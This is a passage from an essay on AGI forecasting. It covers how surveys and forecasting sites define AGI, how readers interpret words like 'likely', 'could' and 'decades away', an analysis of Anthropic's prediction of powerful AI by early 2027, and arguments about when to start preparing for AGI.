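The panelists were also asked about agreement that AGI exists, rather than directly about its arrival. They gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% probability. The experts' conditional median year was 2050, as mentioned earlier, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median year of 2047.

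To find the overall chance by 2050, one multiplies the two answers:

chance by 2050 = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The experts' figures therefore imply about a 20% chance of agreement by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. If the conditional chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, this happens in 2057 or 2058. So someone who reports that experts see a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 puts the date seven or eight years too early.

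These results are approximate, because 80% and 2050 are the medians of two separate lists of answers, and the person in the middle of one list may not be in the middle of the other. An invented panel with three members shows the problem:

| Panelist | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 40% | 60% | 24% |
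| Median | 80% | 50% | 24% |

The medians in the first two columns match those of the real panel. Multiplying them gives 40%, but the median panelist's overall chance is 24%. Different answers with the same medians could just as well put that chance above 40%. Calculating the exact figure for the real panel requires each expert's own pair of answers.

The same survey included narrower and broader events. The median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would be able to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would have a social impact at least comparable to agriculture's. This is well above the 20% or so implied for agreement by 2039 that AGI exists. The comparison is loose, since one figure is an average and the other combines two medians, but it suggests that some panelists expect AI to transform society before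 their colleagues agree that it is AGI.

### Forecasting what other people will say

The institute had already had problems with a question about the panel's future opinion. In 2025 it asked panelists about several scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of this scenario. Others repeated the figure, including Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who wrote on his blog that the average expert thought there was "only a 23% chance" of it.

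The panelists had estimated the share of LEAP's members who would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario was the closest match to the real world, which is not the same as the probability of the scenario. Suppose one forecaster thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, in which case every panelist will choose the rapid scenario, and that otherwise nobody will. On average, this forecaster expects 23% of the panel to choose it. Another forecaster is sure that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario anyway. Both answer "23%", although the second thinks the rapid scenario has no chance.

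The wording "closest match" also means that a panel could unanimously choose the rapid scenario even if some of what it describes hadn't happened.

Critics, including titotal, raised these points in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute reworded both its report and its post. The new version says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match, and that this scenario "matches some of these claims". One person defended the original wording as only slightly inaccurate. That would be fair if panelists were sure to agree in 2030 about which scenario had happened, but this seems unlikely because people already disagree about whether AGI exists.

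Still, the institute had a good reason to ask about the panel's opinion. Nobody can easily measure whether AI outperforms professionals in every occupation, but the institute can count votes. The 2026 AGI question takes the same approach more openly.

### Metaculus's lists of tests

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the need for a vote by listing tests that an AI system must pass. It has two long-running questions, one about a "weakly general" AI system and one about the "first general AI system".

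To count as weakly general, a single AI must pass the kind of Turing test required to win the silver Loebner Prize for chatbots. In a Turing test, judges try to tell the AI from a person. It must also score at least 90% on a test of sentences that take common sense to interpret. It must match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers. And it must learn to explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge in less than 100 hours of play.

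To count as the first general AI system, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can also send images and audio, and control a robot that assembles a complicated model car. It must also answer questions on a wide range of academic subjects, scoring at least 75% in each and 90% on average, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt. In July 2026, the site's combined forecast was August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the first general one.

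Neither list has much to do with jobs. A system could pass all the tests for weakly general AI and be of little use in an office, or fail the Montezuma's Revenge test and still be able to replace most office workers.

| Event | Physical work | Cost limit | Release or use | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Included | Cheaper than people | Not needed | Nobody |
| Full automation of labour | Included | Cheaper than people | Not needed | Nobody |
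| LEAP's AGI | Left out | Five times human cost | Commercially available | Majority of the panel |
| Weakly general AI | Left out | None | Publicly announced | Metaculus |
| First general AI system | Assembling a model car | None | Publicly announced | Metaculus |
| AGI in Astral Codex Ten | Left out | None | Not needed | Nobody |

The date for weakly general AI has moved later in recent years, although AI has improved on most tests. This may be partly because every year without a qualifying system rules out the earliest dates, as described in the previous section. The criteria may also contribute, because somebody has to run all four tests on one system and announce the result, and AI companies have little to gain from doing this. The Loebner contest no longer takes place. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT papers, so even a perfect SAT score might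 not count.

Forecasters therefore have to guess what developers will choose to test and how strictly Metaculus will apply its rules. A later date may mean that they expect a long delay while a system is tested and the question is resolved, or that some of them have become more pessimistic about AI progress. The combined date alone can't show which.

### Whether AGI is already here

All these questions assume that AGI lies in the future. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports that the company thinks AGI may have arrived with Astra or may be about to arrive. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that Astra might mark the start of the AGI era, according to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

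Some people think AGI arrived well before Astra. The *Nature* article of February 2026 made this case for the systems of its time. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had already made it in a 2023 essay, pointing out that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but could barely put a sentence together.

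The argument starts from the premise that a language model needs grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world to predict the next word well. Agüera y Arcas concludes that a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. People can lose their language through brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess, but he says that language models have no such separation between language and reasoning.

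Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, disagrees. He expects a truly intelligent system to learn better than people do from far less reading, whereas today's models need vast amounts of text and computing power. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer, has used Astra and says it only does things he could do himself, but faster. He thinks it lacks a creative spark.

More test results would not settle this dispute, because the two sides want to measure different things. Agüera y Arcas looks at the range of tasks a system can attempt, Bach at how efficiently it learns, and Goertzel at whether it produces something original. By Agüera y Arcas's standard, AGI came years ago. Under LEAP's definition, creativity and efficient learning matter only where they affect performance at work or its cost, so a system could qualify as AGI and still fall short of Bach's standard.

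A small poll found that researchers disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the poll, 22.3% of respondents said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Only 3.9% thought it was impossible.

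Two thirds of these researchers think that AGI already exists or is at most five years away, while the median date in the latest AI Impacts survey is 2042. Opinions may have changed between December 2024 and October 2026, and 103 people are a small sample. But the definitions also differ, and "a wide range" of tasks is a much lower bar than "every task".

Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. Of the 103 people polled, 22.3% said that AGI exists, but only 19.4% said that current methods are sufficient to build it. If AGI exists, current methods were enough, so at least three people didn't give the answer about methods that follows from their answer about AGI. They may have had a more demanding idea of AGI in mind by the time they reached the question about methods.

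### Whether to keep the term

Such results support the case for dropping the term AGI. According to Agüera y Arcas, many people now use it to mean superintelligence, or to ask whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point" and sees no reason for machines to stop there. Musser suggests that anyone who draws a precise line now does so only because they are tired of the debate. Forecasters can instead name the event they care about, such as AI replacing a company's programmers.

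Ord replies, comparing AGI to a cloud on a mountain, that a vague landmark is still useful from far away. This is convincing when the range of possible dates is as wide as his own, because it then hardly matters if two people's definitions of AGI give dates a couple of years apart.

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey in 2023 were a long way from the cloud and still gave dates 69 years apart for nearly the same event. This seems to contradict him, but both questions included a definition. If the gap is a framing effect, it comes from how people answer survey questions, and a more precise definition of AGI would not remove it. The surveys therefore support asking the same question in several ways more than they support abandoning the word.

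The case for dropping the term "AGI" is much stronger for dates only a year or two away, because people's definitions can differ by enough to move the date by more than that. For example, Benaich predicted "AGI 2027", but more than a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll would say that this has already come true.

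## How words for likelihood and time are read

A forecaster can define AGI precisely and still describe its arrival only as "likely", "possible" or "soon". Psychologists call words such as "likely" and "possible" verbal probabilities because they stand in for numbers. Most research on how people understand them comes from intelligence work, climate science and everyday predictions, such as how long a battery will last.

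### Kent's "serious possibility"

In March 1951, US intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the wording, recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the board had in mind. Kent said his own figure was about 65%. This jolted the official, whose staff had read the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the sentence, and their figures ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

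This was the office's 29th estimate, and Kent began to wonder whether the board had ever really agreed on anything. He and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart that gave each phrase a number.

| Phrase | Chance | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | About 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | About 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | About 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | About 10 points |
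| Almost certainly not | 7% | About 5 points |

Kent left "possible" off this scale. He wanted analysts to use it only for things that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds they couldn't estimate. He treated "could", "may" and "might" as synonyms for it. He ruled out "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility" because the adjectives suggest an estimate of the odds, which "possibility" isn't meant to give. He noted that people say "remotely possible" for very low odds, such as below 5%. The physicist Enrico Fermi's "remote possibility", discussed later under the argument from atomic energy, is a phrase of this kind.

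The chart never became compulsory, and Kent himself saw a problem with it. If something important has a 30% chance of happening, calling it "improbable" sounds much more dismissive than the analyst intends. Forecasts of AGI often have this problem. On Kent's scale, someone who sees a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 would have to say that it will probably not arrive by then, and a listener might hear that as a reason to forget about it.

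Kent's evidence was a few conversations with colleagues. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published in the CIA's journal, reported a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

### Readers of climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the United Nations, publishes a scale like Kent's. In its 2007 report, "likely" meant a chance above 66% and "very likely" a chance above 90%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por tested whether readers understood the words this way. They recruited 223 volunteers aged 18 to 71 from the University of Illinois community and showed each of them 13 sentences based on the report. For each sentence, participants gave the probability they thought it was meant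 to convey, and the lowest and highest values that would fit.

The experiment had four groups. One saw only the sentences. Another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The other two saw a numerical range beside each word, the IPCC's own range in one group and a narrower one in the other.

A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Readers generally interpreted the words as closer to the middle of the scale than intended, so likely events seemed less likely and unlikely events more likely. The table of definitions helped only a little. Excluding "more likely than not", readers' ranges matched the official definitions 14% of the time with the table and 6% without it.

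Printing the numbers in the sentence worked better. The share of best estimates outside the official range fell from 53% to 41%. Readers' own ranges also narrowed, from 26 percentage points to 16 for "very likely" and from 30 to 23 for "likely". Readers gave narrower ranges when the printed range was narrower, which suggests that people pay attention to a range's width as well as its position.

Still, 41% is a lot of misreading when the word's meaning is printed next to it. The test sentences may account for some of it. To get enough examples of "unlikely" and "very unlikely", Budescu and colleagues rewrote four sentences, and three of the new versions contained double negatives. One said it was very unlikely that heat waves would not continue to become more frequent. People who lost track of the negatives would have seemed to misunderstand the probability.

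Budescu, Por and colleagues replicated the main result in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, using 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Lay readers again took the words to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. In an experiment reported in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, 1,202 online participants read an invented intelligence assessment that followed a NATO scale. Agreement was significantly better when they saw a range, with or without the word, than when they saw only the word.

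These experiments tested statements about climate and intelligence, so applying their results to AGI is an inference, but a fairly safe one, since the pattern appears in many languages and in more than one subject. Claims about AGI are probably harder to interpret, because a sentence such as "AGI is likely by 2035" is vague about both the event and its probability. In the Illinois experiment, people gave "likely" a higher value when it described a loosely defined event, such as a change in the most extreme hot nights, than when it described a precise rise in sea level. The two sentences differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that vagueness about an event affects how people read the probability.

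The word "likely" can mislead even in a careful forecast. The AI Futures Project wrote in November 2026 that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027. A reader who knows the IPCC scale would read this as a chance above 66%. Kent listed "likely" as a synonym for "probable", which would make it roughly 63–87%. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of the research, one person may consistently use "likely" for anything above 50% and another for anything above 75%. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, had a median date of 2027 for the same event, which by itself commits him to little more than an even chance by the end of that year.

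### "Can", "will" and "possible"

In the climate experiments, participants gave the probability of a stated event. Karl Halvor Teigen and other psychologists have studied the reverse, giving people a word and asking them to choose the outcome that goes with it. In *Can > Will* (Teigen and Filkuková, 2013), participants saw how long a batch of laptop batteries had lasted, from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and completed sentences about the product. They wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours. For *can*, they usually chose 3.5 hours, the highest value, although few batteries lasted that long.

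People who hear that something "can" happen don't see the data behind the claim. In one experiment, participants took "can" to mean "possible" but thought the outcomes it described were probable. This gap between the data and how the word is understood can even appear within one person. Juanchich and colleagues describe a study in which participants looked at a distribution of forecasts for sea-level rise and chose 45 cm as a "possible" rise, although it had only a 10% chance. The same participants then estimated that chance at 50%.

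Which extreme people mention also depends on the listener. Using the same data on the rent for a flat, participants named the highest possible price to someone who wanted to let it and the lowest to someone who wanted to rent it. By analogy, someone urging a government to prepare for AGI has a reason to mention the earliest possible date, and someone calming a worried audience has a reason to mention the latest, even if both have the same forecast.

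However, much of this effect seems to come from the words themselves. When Juanchich and colleagues let people choose their own expression in the experiments described earlier, most people predicted a value from the middle of the distribution. "Likely" also tends to go with middle values. So a forecast does not necessarily describe an extreme, but "could", "can" and "possible" are reasons to suspect that it does.

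Dates are harder to interpret than quantities such as battery life, because either end of the range can count as the extreme. In *How Fast Can You (possibly) Do It*, Løhre and Teigen studied estimates of how long a task would take, where a better performance can mean a smaller number. AGI claims have the same ambiguity: "it could come by 2027" suggests the early end of someone's distribution, and "it could take until 2060" suggests the late end. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei used "could" for both ends, writing that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but could also take much longer. Read this way, his sentence gives the ends of a range but no information about the middle.

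Words for likelihood also steer people towards a decision. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) describes an experiment in which participants advised a woman who was considering a controversial migraine treatment. Nearly all of those told there was "some possibility" it would help advised her to try it, compared with only a third of those told it was "quite uncertain" whether it would help. Yet people took both phrases to mean a chance of about 30–35%. Of those given the chance as a number, 58% recommended the treatment.

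Saying there is "some possibility" that a treatment will work draws attention to its potential success, while calling the outcome "quite uncertain" draws attention to its potential failure. If this carries over to AGI, a reader of "there is some possibility of AGI by 2030" will think of reasons why it might arrive, while a reader of "AGI by 2030 is quite uncertain" will think of obstacles. Two experts who both think the chance is a third could then seem to disagree. Teigen recommends giving both sides in one sentence, as in "it is likely, but far from certain".

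### How people judge a range once the date has passed

Giving a range of years instead of a word avoids some of these problems, but people misread ranges too. They often think every value in a range is equally likely, and they treat its ends as sharp boundaries. *Perceived accuracy of prediction intervals* (2018) examined whether a weather forecaster would seem more accurate simply by predicting a wider range of temperatures. According to Teigen's summary of the results, people judge any outcome within the range as correctly predicted, even one right at the end, but their ratings drop sharply for anything outside it. The forecaster's stated confidence in the range does not affect these ratings.

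Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% interval of 2028 to 2040 for the arrival of AGI. Most people will probably call the forecast right if AGI arrives in 2028, the first year of the range, and wrong if it arrives in 2041, even though the forecaster gave a 10% chance of a date after 2040.

Speakers are also careless about how much confidence a range expresses. When software developers estimated how long various tasks would take, their ranges were equally wide whether they had to be 50%, 75% or 90% sure. An AGI forecaster who gives a range in conversation may therefore not have considered whether they are 50% or 90% sure of it. This is less of a concern with published forecasts that state percentiles.

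### "Soon", "within a decade" and "decades away"

Words for time can be just as vague as words for likelihood. The hypothetical forecaster from earlier, who gives AGI a median of six years and a long tail of later dates, can honestly make all three of the statements below. The chances depend on how many years a listener takes the words to mean.

| Statement | One reading | Chance on this forecaster's curve |
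|---|---|---|
| "AGI could come soon" | Within 2 years | 14% |
| "AGI will probably come within a decade" | Within 10 years | 70% |
| "AGI could be decades away" | 20 years or more | 11% |

Quoted on their own, the first and third statements would seem to come from opposite sides of the debate.

"Within a decade" sets a latest date, so strictly speaking it includes next month, but listeners can reasonably take it to suggest something like six to ten years. Teigen points out that a forecast of "at least 1.5 degrees" of warming makes people expect a figure not far above 1.5, because a speaker who expected much more would have named a higher minimum. By the same reasoning, someone who says "within a decade" probably doesn't expect AGI in two years, or they would have said "within two or three years". This reading is an inference from research on temperatures and quantities, and it won't hold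 for speakers who just like round numbers.

"Decades away" means at least about twenty years, with no upper limit. The phrase suggests twenty or thirty years, although a speaker might equally be thinking of the next century. Speakers usually don't give a probability either. A sceptic who says that AGI is decades away may be nearly certain of it, or may think there is a one in three chance that it comes sooner.

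"Soon" does not specify a length of time. It might mean weeks when a company is talking about its next product and ten years when a historian is talking about a new technology. The meaning of "not in the foreseeable future" depends on how far ahead the speaker claims to see. The phrase could come from someone who is confident about the next fifty years, or from someone who thinks nobody can predict AI more than three years ahead and so is not ruling out AGI in 2031.

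Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, chose a more unusual unit. In September 2024 he wrote that it was possible the world would have superintelligence in "a few thousand days", and added that it might take longer. Wark classes "few" among the words that express a quantity imprecisely but perhaps within a definable range. If "a few thousand" means between two and five thousand, the range is wide:

- 2,000 days is 5.5 years, which ends in March 2030.
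- 3,000 days is 8.2 years, which ends in December 2032.
- 5,000 days is 13.7 years, which ends in June 2038.

"Somewhere between five and fourteen years" would have conveyed the same range. Counting in days makes the date sound closer and more exact, and most people would need a calculator to turn the number into a year.

The word "possible" weakens the claim further. By Kent's definition, it gives no odds. If Altman used it as the participants in Teigen's experiments did, a few thousand days may have been the fastest outcome he had in mind. Since he also said that it might take longer, the statement would not be proved wrong even if there were no superintelligence in 2040. But anyone who took a few thousand days as his best estimate would probably think then that he had been wrong.

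### Anthropic's prediction for early 2027

The clearest example of a company using several of these words for one forecast is the set of AI policy recommendations Anthropic sent to the White House's science and technology office in March 2025. The recommendations concerned what Anthropic calls powerful AI, which matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Amodei's essay adds that such a system could work on its own for days or weeks, and that a company could run millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed.

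In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt, who works at that AI safety organisation, set out to turn the forecast into something that events could prove wrong. He wrote in late 2025 and found that Anthropic's wording varied a good deal:

- Amodei's earlier essay said powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", but might take much longer.
- The blog post about the recommendations said "we expect" it in "late 2026 or early 2027", and cited the essay for this.
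- The recommendations themselves said the company anticipated that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027".
- They also said that it "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

Kent would have read "we expect" as "probable", or about 75%, and would not have assigned odds to "could". The third version combines the two, since the company anticipates that something could happen. Kent disliked "we anticipate" and hoped it would fall out of use. The blog post makes a much stronger claim than the essay it cites. Its deadline is also earlier than that of the recommendations, which include all of 2027 and, because of "as soon as", arguably set no deadline.

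Greenblatt thought that "we expect" sounded like a chance above 50%, while Amodei's "could" and "pretty well on track" sounded more like at least 25%. For the sake of argument, he assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%. He took the statement that powerful AI will be built during the administration to imply perhaps an 80% chance by January 2029.

It is also unclear how many people "we" includes. As far as Greenblatt knew, Amodei and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, were the only people at the company who expected powerful AI so early, though he thought many others expected it only somewhat later. Clark confirmed in September 2025 that something like this was still the company's view. Kent's board members thought they agreed because they had approved the same phrase, whereas Anthropic's staff may know that they disagree. In both cases, an outsider can't tell how many people hold the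 stated view.

For a test, Greenblatt chose three things that powerful AI should be able to do:

- It could carry out AI research and development with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people do now.
- In most scientific fields, it could take over nearly all the research at a given company that people can do remotely.
- It could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though there might not be enough computing power to do them all at once.

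He reads "early 2027" generously as the first half of the year. If AI is obviously incapable of all three by the start of July 2027, he will consider the prediction false. He thinks the first test is the easiest to judge, at least for people at AI companies. Outsiders may have to wait longer, because a company could have such a system without releasing it.

The test doesn't settle cases where AI can do one of the three things but not the others. The prediction isn't clearly false then, but Greenblatt doesn't say it would be true. The deadline also fits only the wording of the blog post, so anyone defending Anthropic could cite the recommendations to argue for a deadline six months later.

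Greenblatt himself put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because it would require much faster progress than the trends of the time suggested. METR's time-horizon trend pointed to AI that, by the end of 2026, could complete 16-hour software tasks about half the time. He estimated that reaching powerful AI by March 2027 would require AI to automate nearly all research engineering by then. He also expected many remaining weaknesses to slow the last steps, and thought powerful AI could come a year or more after AI automated engineering.

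If both forecasts are expressed as probabilities, readers can work out how much the outcome should favour either forecaster. Greenblatt gave a 94% probability to there being no powerful AI by July 2027. If that happens, the comparison with Anthropic depends on what probability readers take Anthropic's words to mean.

| Reading of Anthropic's words | Chance of powerful AI | If it doesn't arrive | If it arrives |
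|---|---|---|---|
| "Could", as Greenblatt hears it | 25% | 1.3 to 1 for Greenblatt | 4 to 1 for Anthropic |
| Greenblatt's assumption | 50% | 1.9 to 1 for Greenblatt | 8 to 1 for Anthropic |
| "We expect", on Kent's scale | 75% | 3.8 to 1 for Greenblatt | 12.5 to 1 for Anthropic |

A failed prediction would count three times as heavily against Anthropic if "we expect" meant 75% as it would if the phrase meant 25%. Under Greenblatt's assumption, a failure would be only modest evidence, and he warns readers not to conclude too much from it. He still thinks Anthropic should admit the mistake if the prediction fails.

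Greenblatt also worked out what Anthropic should expect to see before 2027, so that its prediction could be checked sooner. He compressed the events of the *AI 2027* scenario into about 60% of the time. On this schedule, AI makes a company's research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September, and automates their work by December. Greenblatt himself expected AI to make them only about 1.75 times as fast by the end of 2026. He said he would raise his estimate from 6% to about 15% if the June milestone was met.

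Progress since then seems to have been faster than Greenblatt expected. METR's November estimate implies that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress about 80% faster. Greenblatt had calculated that even engineers working ten times as fast would speed up progress by only about 70%. If both estimates are roughly right, AI was already helping far more than he had expected by that date, although some of the help may have been with work other than engineering. His 6% therefore looks too low given what is known today. But powerful AI could still be far off, and July 2027 is soon.

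### How "short" and "long" changed places

Forecasters often reduce a date to "short timelines" or "long timelines". These labels are relative to what other people expect, which has changed a great deal. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls that before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" argued that extremely advanced AI might arrive within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years. People with "long timelines" saw no evidence that it would arrive in the next 30 years or so. In 2016, one author wrote 8,500 words defending the claim that there was more than a 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036, which Toner uses to show that even this claim once required strong evidence.

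In the 2016 debate, ten years would have been one of the shorter forecasts for AGI. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that AGI was about a decade away, many people in the field heard it as pessimism. Many of his listeners now expected AGI within a few years. Karpathy replied that ten years was an optimistic forecast and seemed otherwise only in comparison with the hype.

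Greenblatt's position was also hard to label. He was the sceptic in the argument over Anthropic's prediction, but in late 2025 he thought that transformative AI was plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten, and that society was "massively underpreparing" for it.

The labels "long" and "short" have not shifted for everybody. A commenter on Toner's essay objected that long timelines had become short only among the people Toner knew in tech. Two months earlier, somebody had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, and they laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". The commenter allowed that the physicists might not know the latest AI, but thought that people in tech might equally underestimate how hard physics is. One anecdote can't show what scientists in general believe, but it does show why anyone reporting that "even people with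 long timelines now expect AGI by 2040" needs to specify which people they mean.

### Whether vague words are a fault

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) explain in *Verbal probabilities* that many organisations prefer words to numbers for stating likelihood because words express vagueness and avoid false precision. An exact figure can suggest a calculation where there was only a guess. Teigen describes a principle that a statement should be as precise as the speaker's knowledge. On this view, "there is a 37% chance of AGI by 2031" is worse than "AGI may well arrive by the early 2030s", unless the speaker has some basis for choosing 37% over 30% or 45%.

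Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he mildly criticized as "poets", made a similar case. One accused him of using artificial definitions to give language a "bogus precision". They also argued that many readers are poets too and will miss the exact meaning however carefully a writer chooses the words. The Illinois experiment gives this last argument some support, since a table of definitions barely helped.

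Kent argued that people often choose vague phrases to avoid responsibility. "Serious possibility" sounds like a judgment, but the writer can't be proved wrong whatever happens. Someone who says "AGI could come within a few years" is similarly protected, because they can claim to have foreseen AGI if it arrives and point out that they only said "could" if it doesn't. Some of this caution is politeness or modesty, but listeners usually can't tell it from evasion.

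When forecasts give numbers, readers can at least score them against each other, as in the comparison of Greenblatt with Anthropic. To score a forecast that says "could", someone must first choose a number for the word, and a speaker who turns out to be wrong can always reject that number.

A range of probabilities addresses much of the worry about false precision, which is mainly an argument against exact figures. Budescu (2016) suggested that the IPCC's authors should be free to print a narrower range beside a word when the evidence allows, such as "likely (65–75%)". An AI company could do the same and write that powerful AI by the middle of 2027 is "about as likely as not (35–65%)". The company would then be admitting that nobody knows the exact figure while ruling out 10% and 90%. In the Illinois experiment, Budescu and colleagues suspected that readers' interpretations often varied more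 than the opinions of the scientists who wrote the report. If that is also true of AI forecasters, their words make them seem less certain than they are.

Some speakers cannot estimate the odds, and Kent reserved the word "possible" for them. When officials insisted on figures that nobody could estimate, his office sometimes supplied them as "assumptions for planning", with a warning printed across the tables in red. OpenAI has done something similar. Greenblatt quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describing automated AI research by March 2028 as an internal goal that the company plans around, and saying that it "may be quite wrong about" the dates. Readers can't get a probability from that, but they do have a warning not to treat 2028 as a forecast.

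## What near and distant dates do to concern, policy and investment

People often use AGI dates as reasons to act or to wait. Someone who says that AGI is decades away may conclude that nobody needs to act yet. That conclusion also depends on how long preparation takes, which speakers usually leave out. If AGI is thirty years away, the government of a country that needs five years to prepare can wait, but the government of one that needs forty is already late.

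Nobody knows how long preparation for AGI would take. It might include research on how to control very capable AI systems, new laws, officials who understand the technology, and changes to schools and welfare. Laws alone can take years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024, with most of its obligations due to apply later.

The arrival date is also uncertain, so a planner has to ask how likely AGI is to arrive before the country is ready. Suppose someone's forecast has the same lopsided shape as in the earlier example, but a median of 30 years. This person can honestly say AGI is "decades away".

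| Preparation takes | Chance AGI comes first if work starts now | Chance AGI comes first if work starts in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 years | 4% | 24% |
| 15 years | 24% | 43% |

Waiting ten years adds roughly 20 percentage points to the risk in every row. But the last column is for a country that does nothing for those ten years, even if signs of AGI appear. A government that watches for signs and starts preparing when it sees them will do better if they appear early enough. Waiting is safe only if they leave enough time to finish preparing.

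### The case for waiting

In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. The serious argument behind the joke is that nobody lives on Mars, so anyone who wrote a housing policy for it today would waste time and probably get the policy wrong.

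Attention is limited, so a parliament that spends a month on AGI has a month less for everything else. Technology is also hard to predict. In 2010 few people would have guessed that the most capable AI systems of the 2020s would be chatbots trained on huge amounts of text, so detailed safety rules written then might have covered the wrong kind of machine. People who start later will know more about the systems they face.

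AI already does harm. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a UK House of Lords committee thought that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyber attacks and disinformation. But the committee also thought catastrophic risks couldn't be ruled out, and it noted the lack of early-warning indicators. That lack weakens the case for waiting to act, because a government can't rely on a warning it doesn't know how to recognize.

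Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, answered Ng in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He thought Mars was a poor comparison because nobody is trying to fill Mars with people, whereas companies and universities are putting enormous resources into making AI more capable. He thought a closer comparison would be a project to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Russell also imagined astronomers finding an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in fifty years. Nobody would wait until the last year to start work, he argued, because nobody could know in advance how long a solution would take.

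The asteroid example is a better argument for preparing for a distant event than for one that is hard to foresee. Astronomers would know the asteroid's size, path and date of impact, and engineers could start designing something to deflect it, but nobody has comparable information about AGI.

In a 2014 essay on when to do work that reduces the risk of human extinction, Toby Ord argued that people see distant threats less clearly, so work aimed at a specific danger is usually more effective when the danger is close. He thought other kinds of work are better done early, because a small change of direction has more effect before most of the effort has been spent, and expertise and a research community take time to build. On this view, someone who thinks AGI is thirty years away should train researchers now and leave detailed regulations until later.

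*Big bang, low bar* also argues that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. So "probably not for decades" isn't enough to justify a government spending nothing, though the argument doesn't establish how much it should spend.

The case for waiting is also weaker in late 2026 than it was when Ng made his joke. Even Ord, whose median date is 2038, gives transformative AI about a 10% chance of arriving within three years, so preparation that takes five years might not be finished in time, even if it started now.

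### The near-term and long-term camps

Disagreements like these have divided researchers in AI ethics into a near-term camp, which studies harms such as biased decisions by existing systems, and a long-term camp, which worries about AGI and human extinction. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argue that this division runs together several separate choices:

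- whether to study today's AI systems or much more capable ones
- whether to look at immediate effects or at effects far in the future
- whether to keep to well-understood problems or include speculative ones
- whether to consider harms of every size or concentrate on the most extreme.

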